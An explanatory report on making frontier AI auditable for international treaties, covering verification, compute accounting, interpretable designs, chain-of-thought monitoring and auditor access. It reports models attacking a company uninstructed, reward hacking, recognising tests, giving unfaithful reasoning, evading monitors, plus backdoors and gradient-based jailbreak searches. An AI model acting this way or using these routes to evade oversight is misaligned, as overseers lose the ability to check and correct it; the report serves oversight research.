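# Transparent and auditable AI systems as a basis for international oversight of catastrophic risk

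## What is an auditable AI system, and what would an auditor check?

An auditable AI system is one whose design and records allow an independent outsider to test claims about it. The idea comes from fields such as financial accounting, where auditors examine private books and publish conclusions that investors can rely on without seeing the books. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines auditability as the features of a system, and the technical and organisational processes behind it, that make an audit possible; the audit is the examination itself. The difference matters because a company can consent to an audit of a system that nobody can usefully audit, for example because it kept no record of the data it trained on.

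Auditable AI has drawn international interest because harm from AI could cross borders. Governments and researchers have begun to ask whether states could agree to limit the most dangerous AI activities and let an international body check compliance. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that trusted, confidential ways of checking claims about frontier AI could help prevent an arms race.

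### How developers make a frontier model, and where evidence arises

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. It is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights during training. It feeds examples to the network, measures the error in the outputs and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, repeating this an enormous number of times. The developer ends up with a final set of weights, and anyone who copies them has the model.

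The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first gather and filter data, much of it from the internet. Pre-training then runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Developers measure the amount of calculation used, called compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. During training they save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Post-training refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Finally, the developer builds a system around the model, with tools, such as a web browser, and filters that block some requests.

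Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs. It happens during tests, in customer products, and inside the company, where staff may use a model that has not been released to the public. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, which uses extra compute.

All of these steps leave traces. Data collection leaves the dataset and the code that filtered it. Training leaves checkpoints and logs, and it keeps thousands of chips running and drawing power for a long time. Post-training leaves more checkpoints and the results of tests that developers run between rounds. The finished system has configuration files, and inference leaves prompts, outputs and timestamps if someone decided to keep them. Developers keep changing models, filters and tools after release, so an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks,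 as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public and policymakers have limited information about how companies develop, safeguard and test most advanced models, and the least about models that companies use only internally.

### The catastrophes at issue

The fear about mass-casualty weapons is that a model could guide an untrained person through making a biological or chemical weapon. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule this out. It remains hard to say how much the difficulty of getting materials still hinders such people.

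Large cyberattacks are a more immediate concern because criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that uses software tools with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this, but its evidence stops before December 2025, so the judgement does not cover the models of late 2026.

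### Transparency, interpretability, auditability, verification

These four ideas are easy to confuse, and an oversight scheme that provides one of them can appear to provide the others.

Transparency means that the developer discloses information, for example by publishing a model's test scores. The disclosure may be honest and complete, but readers have no way to tell. Brundage and colleagues note that public information seldom gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results. More disclosure would only partly help, because some details are rightly secret, such as a full account of how a model might help someone make a weapon, which weapon-makers could use.

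Interpretability means understanding what a model computes internally and why that produces its outputs. Disclosure alone does not provide this understanding. Anyone can download an open-weight model and inspect every number in it, but researchers still understand the inner workings of models poorly. Some researchers hope to do better with models designed from the start to be understandable. An explanation is useful to an auditor only if it supports a check, which a plausible story composed after the fact does not. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, judges explanation tools by whether they help auditors find out, for example, that a system relies on a prohibited attribute.

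An AI system is auditable when an outsider can test a claim about it. The auditor needs access to non-public information and preserved records, but does not need to understand the system fully. An accountant can compare a ledger with bank statements without understanding the firm's trading strategy, and an auditor can likewise repeat a test on a model whose internals nobody can explain.

Verification adds an opponent. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. The check has to hold even if the party under inspection wants to deceive the inspector. (Usage varies here: Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming any specific claim, and mark the harder case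 by separating honest error from deliberate deception.)

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, and only the upper two address deliberate deception by the company. They call the highest level "treaty-grade". In January 2026 they judged that neither of the upper two was yet technically or organisationally feasible. An international body would therefore need the kind of audit that is furthest from existing practice, and companies' cooperation with friendly auditors is only weak evidence that a treaty would work.

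### The model, the organisation and the hardware

An auditor can examine a model and the system around it, the developer and how its people make decisions, and the computing hardware everything runs on. Brundage and colleagues argue that a lead auditor has to consider all three together, because an auditor can reach a correct finding about one part and still misjudge the whole.

An audit can miss risks in several ways. A company keeps many models, including research versions and special builds for particular customers, so an auditor may certify the flagship and never see a riskier model. The same checkpoint can become more dangerous when an engineer gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter. A company can also guard its public product carefully but leave the stored weights exposed, which would let a thief run the model without safeguards. This last worry has some basis, since at least two frontier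 AI companies have already had research secrets stolen.

An international agreement might well depend on a claim such as "this model was tested for biological-weapons risk before it was used." *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, gives a sample rule that would require developers to test future frontier models for how much they increase access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before large-scale deployment.

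Nearly every word in the claim needs a precise definition. "This model" could mean an earlier checkpoint than the one on sale. "Tested" could mean a single afternoon of testing with the safety filters on, which would not show what the model can do without them. "Used" might or might not include use by the developer's own staff.

| Where the auditor looks | Evidence for the claim | What stays open |
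|---|---|---|
| Model | A fresh run of the biological-risk test, with safeguards on and off; a comparison between the tested checkpoint and the deployed one | Whether anyone ran the test before first use |
| Organisation | The dated test report, the release checklist and the record of who approved release; interviews with the staff who ran the test | Whether the paperwork matches what ran on the chips |
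| Hardware | Records of which weights ran, where and when; an account of all compute used between the test and the release | Whether the test was any good |

An auditor can test how a model behaves today, but needs records to establish what the company did in the past. Documents carry dates, but employees can backdate them. Hardware records link a set of model weights to a time and place. The most reliable form is attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about which software, model or data it is running, though the signature is only as trustworthy as the chip that produces it. The auditor can also use compute accounting, which compares how much computation a data centre could have done with how much its operator declared. A large gap in the weeks after a test might mean that the developer kept training the model and released a different version from the one it tested.

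Much of the value comes from comparing these records. Suppose the company's only report of the test gives a start date of 10 March, but the inference logs show engineers using the model for ordinary work from 2 March. Neither record is suspicious alone, but together they refute the claim, at least if "used" includes internal use. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, would be well placed to notice the conflict.

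Harack (2026) notes in *AI Verification* that a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, so the tester has secrets to protect as well as the developer. A developer who sees the questions in advance can also train the model to pass without removing the danger. Keeping the questions secret does not fully solve this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now distinguish between test settings and real use more often, which could hide a dangerous capability until after release.

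Even if a verifier proves beyond doubt that a model scored below some threshold, the model may still be unsafe. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that someone must also show, by separate analysis, that the threshold tracks the actual danger.

### Why rival states want checks before they accept limits

A state that holds back its own AI development while a rival pushes forward may weaken its own industry and still face the dangers of the rival's systems. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI system that, if badly secured, would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. They also cite signs that lawmakers in both the United States and China had backed away from stricter rules for fear of falling behind the other country.

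*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would prefer mutual restraint to an unlimited race, but each does best by racing while the other holds back. Since neither can see what the other is doing, both race.

A state might need more confidence in a rival's compliance than the rival's word alone can provide. Suppose the state gains G from mutual restraint, compared with having no agreement, and loses L if it keeps to the limit while its rival secretly cheats. If it puts the probability of the rival's compliance at p, its expected gain from keeping the agreement is pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive only when p is greater than L / (G + L). If L is nine times G, p has to exceed 90%.

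Inspections can raise p, and when they catch a violation early, they also lower L by letting the injured state withdraw before it has lost much. They must also deter cheating, because in a true prisoner's dilemma even a state that trusts its rival completely gains by cheating, unless it expects inspectors to find out.

Harack and colleagues point to a precedent from the last years of the Cold War, when new methods for verifying missiles widened the range of realistic agreements and eventually enabled the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the evidence that would prove compliance includes weights, training methods and perhaps military uses. A state that reveals these may make itself less secure, so the distrust that leads states to want inspections also gives them a reason to refuse them.

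### Declared and undeclared use

Baker and colleagues' scheme would rely on organisations with large amounts of AI compute to declare, confidentially, what they own and what they do with it. A use of large-scale compute is declared if the operator has reported it to the verifier, and undeclared otherwise. The scheme tracks compute because chips are physical objects, whereas data and algorithms take up little space and are easy to copy. Electricity has too many other uses to be a good guide by itself.

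A verifier can check a declared use for two problems. The declaration may be false, as when an operator reports training one model but trains another. Or it may be accurate but describe a violation that the operator hopes nobody will notice, such as training data that includes prohibited biological sequences. For undeclared use, the verifier has to establish that there is none. An operator could run a secret job in a data centre that inspectors know about, or use a hidden data centre or chips scattered over many sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's work gives a similar account of what treaty members need to know: where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting AI systems can do.

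The evidence in the table above covers only models that the developer has acknowledged. A company could pass all of those checks while running a second, untested model somewhere else. Baker and colleagues observe that examining only the products on sale would miss a disinformation operation, a fleet of models built for cyberattacks, or unsafe research that never reaches a customer.

They add that a verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest part, because a rational violator will choose the easiest way to evade it. If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, the scheme's chance of catching a determined violator is closer to 20% than 90%.

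Baker and colleagues also limit the scheme to uses on the scale of thousands of high-end chips running for several months, partly to avoid intruding on small laboratories and private computers. Declarations would cover training a frontier model and deploying it to millions of people, but not necessarily running a stolen copy of the weights on a modest number of chips. Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model may not need large-scale deployment to be dangerous.

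## Can an AI system be designed so that inspectors can understand it?

An inspector with a full copy of a frontier model's weights can reproduce every calculation the model performs but may still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay he wrote as OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026) compares research on these models to neuroscience: researchers can identify small mechanisms, but nobody can fully describe the whole system's behavior. Several groups have therefore tried to design models that are easier to understand from the start. Some of these designs cost far more than others. The only one frontier developers have adopted is reasoning in readable text, and they did so mainly because it makes models more capable.

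### Why the weights explain so little

Most frontier language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention copies information from earlier tokens, and units called neurons combine this information and add the result to the list. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

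An inspector with white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and internal activity, can record all the intermediate numbers the model computes, called activations. But these numbers have no labels. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so an inspector who sees it activate cannot tell which of them the model has detected.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes superposition, one hypothesis for why individual neurons are hard to interpret. On this view, a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so training spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. Examining weights instead does not help much. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that one weight can belong to many mechanisms and contribute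 differently to each. Compiled software is also hard to read, but each instruction in it does one definite job, and nothing in ordinary training pushes a neural network towards that kind of order.

### Setting most weights to zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to give small transformers a more orderly internal structure by limiting their connections. They trained the models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model has very few connections, so training cannot easily spread a concept across many neurons.

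To test whether this made behaviour easier to isolate, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of components that could do the task while every other component was held at its average value. Researchers call such a set, with its connections, a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models that predicted text equally well.

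The quotation-mark circuit has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron in an early layer detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention mechanism finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. When the researchers deleted only the circuits from the network, performance on the tasks collapsed, which is good evidence that those circuits were responsible for it.

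A second circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. If that explanation is right, a very long list should dilute the average and cause a mistake. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An inspector would want explanations like this because they predict failures before anyone observes them.

Checking that a developer had used the method would be easy, since anyone with the weight file can count the zeros. The inspector could then repeat the circuit search for a behaviour of interest and delete the circuit to see whether the behaviour disappears. Reading the circuits takes longer. Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each of the three they interpreted by hand, which they had picked because they looked simple. The main components of the list-nesting circuit have 283 connections to the rest of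 the network, and the researchers doubted that anyone could trace it without knowing the task in advance. That is a serious problem for an inspector looking for an unforeseen danger, who has no task to start from.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This is somewhat encouraging, but the tests again used very small models.

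Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. If a dense model takes three months to train, a comparable sparse model would take 25 to 250 years on the same chips. No frontier system uses the method, and Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way, though they see room for improvement. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

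The researchers suggest more modest uses for sparse models. One is to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and learn from them which patterns to look for in larger systems. Another is to train a sparse counterpart to an existing dense model on a narrow subject, such as deception, with layers that translate between the two. In an early trial, when the researchers altered the component for quotation type in a sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model shifted towards the other quotation mark.

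### Routing decisions through named concepts

An older idea is to make a model base its output on a fixed set of named concepts. Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020, for tasks much narrower than general conversation. Suppose a model grades arthritis from X-rays. Its first stage converts the image into scores for concepts that a doctor would recognise, such as narrowing of the joint. Its second stage computes the grade from those scores alone. If the second stage is a weighted sum, an inspector can calculate how much each concept contributed to the grade, and can change one score to see how the grade changes.

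The design has two well-known weaknesses. First, the bottleneck can discard useful information that isn't on the list of concepts, which reduces accuracy, as *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such designs, explains. Second, and worse for an inspector, a component that predicts a concept may also carry other information, as Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. For example, the score for joint narrowing might also encode which hospital took the X-ray, and the second stage could use that without anyone noticing. They propose penalizing any information beyond the named concept during training. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead proposes that the first stage describe an image in ordinary words and that a separate classifier receive only the description.

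General-purpose language models need a far larger vocabulary of concepts, and *From Found to Designed* (2026) notes that researchers have only recently begun to build explicit concepts into the models' core structure. One ambitious attempt is Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they built it. They extracted hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, then trained a labelling program and used it to annotate over a trillion tokens of text.

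Just before the output, Steerling-8B separates its internal state into named concepts, a part for information that no named concept covers, and a remainder. These add up to the whole, so the score of every candidate token divides exactly:

score = named concepts + unnamed information + remainder

An inspector could see how much of a suspicious answer came through named concepts, then suppress one and rerun the model. The model also traces its outputs to similar training data, which might help check a developer's claim to have removed certain material before training.

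The reported trade-off is small. The concept layer takes up 4% of the model's parameters. Steerling-8B scored within roughly 10% of the average for open models of similar size, although those models were trained with 2 to 16 times more compute. Madsen and colleagues also trained models across a thousandfold range of compute and found that the penalty stayed fixed while their measures of interpretability improved.

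If this held at the frontier, it would remove much of the economic objection to understandable models. However, the company tested its own product on measures it had chosen, at a scale well below the frontier, and no frontier system is known to contain such a layer. The exact division of scores guarantees that the contributions add up, but not that the component labelled "chemistry" carries only chemistry, so Almudévar and colleagues' objection still needs an answer. An unfamiliar danger would also be more likely to appear in the unnamed part, where an inspector can measure the amount of activity but not what it means.

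### Reasoning in readable text

A readable chain of thought is the only understandable feature that frontier systems already have. Developers introduced it to get better answers to hard questions, but it also provides a partial record of how the model reached those answers.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called monitoring a model's written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. The group included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They argue that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only so many consecutive steps before it produces a token. On a hard problem, it therefore has to write down intermediate results and read them back. They add that models struggle to keep information out of this text even when instructed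 to.

He also lists ways the opportunity could disappear. The text could drift away from legible English. Developers could train models on how their reasoning looks, which would reward presentable over honest reasoning, and other training could indirectly have the same effect. New architectures could let models reason in internal numbers without writing anything.

The early evidence was encouraging. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the reasoning of a stronger OpenAI model, o3-mini, as it worked on coding tasks. They wanted to detect reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a task's scoring without doing what its designers intended. They found that reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. This matters for inspection because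 inspectors might have to check a powerful model with the help of a weaker one they trust.

Readable reasoning has also helped investigators after an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without being instructed to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened (Kahn 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*).

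None of this proves that the text reflects the real reasoning, since a model could reach its answer one way and write down another. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests for this problem. In some, testers change something in the prompt, confirm that the change affects the answers, and then check whether a monitor could detect that influence by reading the reasoning. Others measure a property of the output, such as cheating on a coding task, and check whether a monitor could have predicted it.

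OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the reasoning of Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, was less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, at most reasoning lengths. The main cause was that Astra wrote shorter and less informative reasoning, and more often wrote almost none. Most of the gap closed when Astra reasoned at length.

In one set of health questions, testers changed the prompt in a way that shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's written reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. An inspector who read that reasoning would find it sensible and complete, and would be wrong about why the model answered as it did. Yet Astra's final answers to the same questions acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's had. Monitors given only actions and final outputs scored higher on Astra overall, though OpenAI attributes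 part of that gain to quirks of the tests. Monitors given everything generally did worse.

UK AISI tested how well Astra could solve competition mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. It estimated that Astra could solve half of the problems that take a human 30.9 minutes, while Sol could solve half of those that take 3.6 minutes. Astra also followed instructions about what its reasoning should contain 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. UK AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, and it did not test whether Astra actually escapes monitoring.

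It also found that outside testers relied on summaries of the reasoning, and in some long tests up to 80% of those summaries were missing. An inspector would need guaranteed access to the original text.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accepts that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, and concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. It adds that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, so the model appears to have become both better behaved and harder to check. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". He gives three causes: models now mix their reasoning with tool use and communication that developers have to supervise, they are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they are more capable without writing their reasoning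 out.

Outside experts also worried about Astra's architecture. According to Kahn, part of Astra uses a looped transformer, in which a block of layers processes the same material several times before the model writes a token. Each pass adds reasoning without producing text. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible, and that monitoring might get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Looping would probably improve a model's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning, but so would better pre-training, and the published test results can't separate the two effects. Only a comparison of similar models with and without loops could do that.

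Several experts Kahn quotes were less concerned about Astra than about other companies following OpenAI's lead and going further. Those companies have a strong incentive to do so, because studies have found that looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less compute. A developer that gave up looping to keep its models readable might therefore need two to ten times as much compute for the same performance. That penalty is significant, but much smaller than the one for weight-sparse models.

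### Designs that come with a safety argument

An inspector might not need to understand a model if its developer could supply a safety case that the inspector could check. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets out what a safety case based on readable reasoning would have to show. First, the model must be unable to cause a catastrophe without writing its reasoning down. Second, monitors must be able to catch dangerous plans when the model does write its reasoning down.

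UK AISI's result weakens the first step. Solving half-hour mathematics problems without written reasoning is far from causing a catastrophe, but the figure rose more than eightfold between two models, and further increases would weaken the step more.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) aims for a much stronger guarantee, using three components: a mathematical model of the world that the AI system acts on, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification within that world model. The inspector would check the proof. This is attractive for international oversight because checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, and neither side has to trust the other's judgement about what is happening inside the network.

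The proof is only as good as the world model and the specification it relies on. Engineers can describe the relevant behaviour of a computer chip or a power grid quite precisely, but nobody can describe with similar precision everything that might follow when a general-purpose assistant answers a question about virology. Pachocki says researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model's trained behaviour carries over to new situations and are unlikely to develop one soon without more powerful AI. The framework therefore seems better suited to narrow systems in well-understood settings than to the models that worry governments most.

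*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. It would generate theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with explicit probabilities. It could also screen the actions proposed by a less trustworthy system, blocking any whose estimated probability of harm was too high. Inspectors could read its theories and check its probabilities against events, although the rarest and worst events would provide few data points. The paper does not present a frontier-scale version, so it is unknown how much capability the design would sacrifice.

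### Reading an ordinary model after training

The alternative to all these designs is to let developers build whatever performs best and to study the result. This does not reduce the models' capability, and it works to a degree on models that companies sell.

A sparse autoencoder, one of the main tools, is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from a very large set. Many of the features correspond to recognisable concepts, which partly undoes superposition. Connecting these features into a full explanation is harder. Gao and colleagues describe earlier work in which circuits built from such features had thousands of components and hundreds of thousands of connections. Their own quotation-mark circuit had nine connections, but it performed a much easier task in a much weaker model.

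Attribution graphs trace how a model's features influence one another as it produces a particular answer. *J-Space* (2026), a commentary on this line of work, recounts that Anthropic researchers used them on Claude 3.5 Haiku and found, among other things, multi-step reasoning and advance planning of rhymes. Gao and colleagues object that the graphs do not fully explain attention, and that researchers have to draw a new one for each prompt to get a clear picture. A graph may therefore explain why a model refused one request for weapons advice but leave an inspector unsure about the next request.

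Madsen and colleagues make the more general criticism that a tool may show that a model contains some information without showing that the model uses it, because training never ensured that the explanation matched the computation. They are promoting a rival approach, but their point is sound. Careful researchers respond to it by changing the internal representation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes too.

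Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with a new technique called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations would alter the model's final internal state, at the current token and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. The average is a matrix J. To read an activation h, they compute

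lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here W is the model's own table for converting its final state into token scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say at some point, even if it never does.

The words often described unspoken intermediate steps. In safety tests, "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared when the model was deliberating strategically, even if its output did not mention them. The lens also showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had previously behaved well. In a model they had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

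An inspector could act on these findings, which came from ordinary transformers, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers. Gurnee and colleagues say that it captures the underlying structure only approximately and incompletely. An inspector who sees "trick" in the readings has a lead, but one who doesn't see it has learned much less, because the model may represent the same plan in a form that the lens misses. Yet an international agreement will often depend on the claim that something dangerous is absent.

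Pachocki hopes to combine readable reasoning with monitors that have direct access to a model's internals. This makes sense because reasoning that the model no longer writes out must still happen in its activations.

### Does oversight need understandable models?

Proponents of requiring understandable architectures argue that the alternatives are weak. Researchers have not fully explained any frontier model after training, and the reasoning these models write out is becoming less reliable. Proponents conclude that states should not build systems in a form that makes it impossible to find out what they would do in a crisis.

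Much of an agreement could still work for models that nobody understands, because inspectors can check records and hardware for any model. For example, Baker and colleagues' sample rule on testing for weapons risk requires a good test, an honest record and a way to match the tested weights to the deployed ones, but it doesn't require anyone to know why the model gave its answers.

An inspector who understood every circuit in a model would still need these checks to confirm that it was the model in the data centre and that no opaque model was running nearby. The risk of a hidden opaque model would be acute with weight-sparse models, because a developer could cheat by training an equally capable dense model with a hundredth or a thousandth of the compute.

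A burdensome design requirement also makes an agreement harder to accept. In the earlier example, a state that stood to lose nine times as much from a rival's cheating as it gained from mutual restraint needed to be more than 90% confident of compliance. If building understandable models halved the gain and left the loss unchanged, the state would need to be more than about 95% confident. In practice the loss would probably grow too, since the honest state would fall behind its rival faster.

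Records and hardware checks are weakest on claims about how a model will behave in untested situations. They can prove that a model took a test and received a certain score, but not that the score reflects what it would do elsewhere, particularly if it recognises tests. To check such claims, an inspector needs some evidence from inside the model. Gurnee and colleagues produced such evidence without any special architecture in their experiment that removed the signs of test recognition. Oversight therefore needs some interpretability for the claims that are hardest to verify, but requiring every developer to adopt an interpretable architecture would be premature while the only one with well-studied circuits needs at least 100 times more compute.

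A less demanding rule would stop developers from making models harder to read than they already are. Kahn reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, described preserving readable reasoning as one of the industry's few red lines, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, also formerly of OpenAI, called for a common standard with "thoughtful technical specifications". Pachocki wants binding safety requirements for continued development and suggests that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them.

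Such a standard might limit how much computation a model can do between written tokens. An inspector with the model's code could count the layers and loops, and hardware attestation could help confirm that the same code ran in the data centre. A ban on training models to produce presentable reasoning would be harder to check, because it concerns how a model was trained and not the finished model.

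A limit on architecture would also miss part of the problem because, if Pachocki is right about the causes, models will keep getting better at reasoning without text even if their designs stay the same. A standard could instead set a ceiling on the measured ability, such as how hard a problem a model can solve without writing anything down. That would cover every cause of the decline, but developers have no established way to bring a model back under the ceiling without making it less capable.

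## What can auditors find with different kinds of access to a model?

An auditor with black-box access can only type questions into a model and read the answers, so they cannot use interpretability tools. As far as the public knew in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had little more than this. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a serious auditor also needs to see inside the model and into the developer's records. Later evidence mostly supports them, but it comes from a handful of experiments, and it shows what auditors miss with limited access more clearly than what they can reliably find with more.

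### The ladder of access

Casper and colleagues classify access by the tests it makes possible. The table lists the main kinds of access in rough order. Each row includes a question that auditors could not settle with the access in the row above.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The model's final answers | Does the system give dangerous help when someone asks for it this way? |
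| Queries with reasoning and probabilities | The raw chain of thought and the probability of each possible next token | When the model refused, how close did it come to complying? |
| Weights and internal activity | Every number in the model, and the activations as it runs | Does the model register that it is being tested, even if it never writes so? |
| Fine-tuning | The right to train a copy of the model further | Has the model lost a dangerous ability, or only learned to refuse? |
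| "Outside-the-box" access | Training data, code, documents and conversations with staff | Did the developer train the model on the test questions? |

The order of the rows is debatable. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, puts it a level lower, alongside probabilities and partial views of the internals. Either choice is reasonable, because a developer can run the fine-tuning on its own servers without showing anyone the weights, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5 customers. The last row isn't higher than the others so much as separate from them, since an auditor could have all the weights without knowing what the staff knew, or have extensive documents about a model without ever having run it.

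### What queries miss

If an auditor asks a model for help with a nerve agent and gets it, that proves the danger exists, but 3,000 refusals prove much less. If the prompts were a random sample of some kind of request, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model complies with fewer than about one in 1,000 requests of that kind, but can't conclude anything about other kinds. For example, someone might have trained in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible triggers to try.

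Seeing a model's output probabilities helps auditors find rare failures. Suppose a model starts to comply with a certain request once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor who can only query the model would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it happen. An auditor who can also see the probabilities could calculate the chance of the words that begin a compliant answer almost immediately.

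An auditor who can only query a system also cannot study the model separately from the filters around it, as Casper and colleagues point out. The system's refusals might all come from a filter, in which case a thief who copied the weights would have a model that complies with harmful requests.

With the weights, an auditor can calculate gradients, which show how a small change in each internal number would change the output. The auditor can then search systematically for harmful inputs. Tokens can't be changed by tiny amounts, so the usual methods use the gradient to suggest which tokens to swap and keep the swaps that work best. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that no human tester would think to type. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by optimising strings against open-weight models and then trying them on the closed ones. Attackers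 can therefore find inputs that an auditor who relies on hand-written prompts would miss.

An auditor with white-box access can also alter a model's activations directly instead of relying on prompts. Prompts affect the answer only through the activations, so a model that stays safe when its activations are altered gives stronger assurance than one that has only behaved safely on many prompts. However, the test can raise false alarms because it may push the model into a state that no real prompt would produce.

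White-box access is most valuable for checking claims that something is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. An auditor with only black-box access can collect examples and look for a pattern, while one with white-box access can also train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the activations contain no information about the user's politics, the model has nothing to tailor its answers to. Queries cannot provide this kind of evidence, but the test will often be inconclusive, because a capable model probably does represent the user's politics and a classifier can fail because it was a poor one.

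Auditors can fine-tune a model to learn what someone could do with stolen or leaked weights. Developers usually deal with dangerous knowledge by training the model to refuse, but Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid this training. If a few dozen examples are enough to bring out expert-level answers, the model almost certainly had the knowledge already, since so few examples could hardly have taught it.

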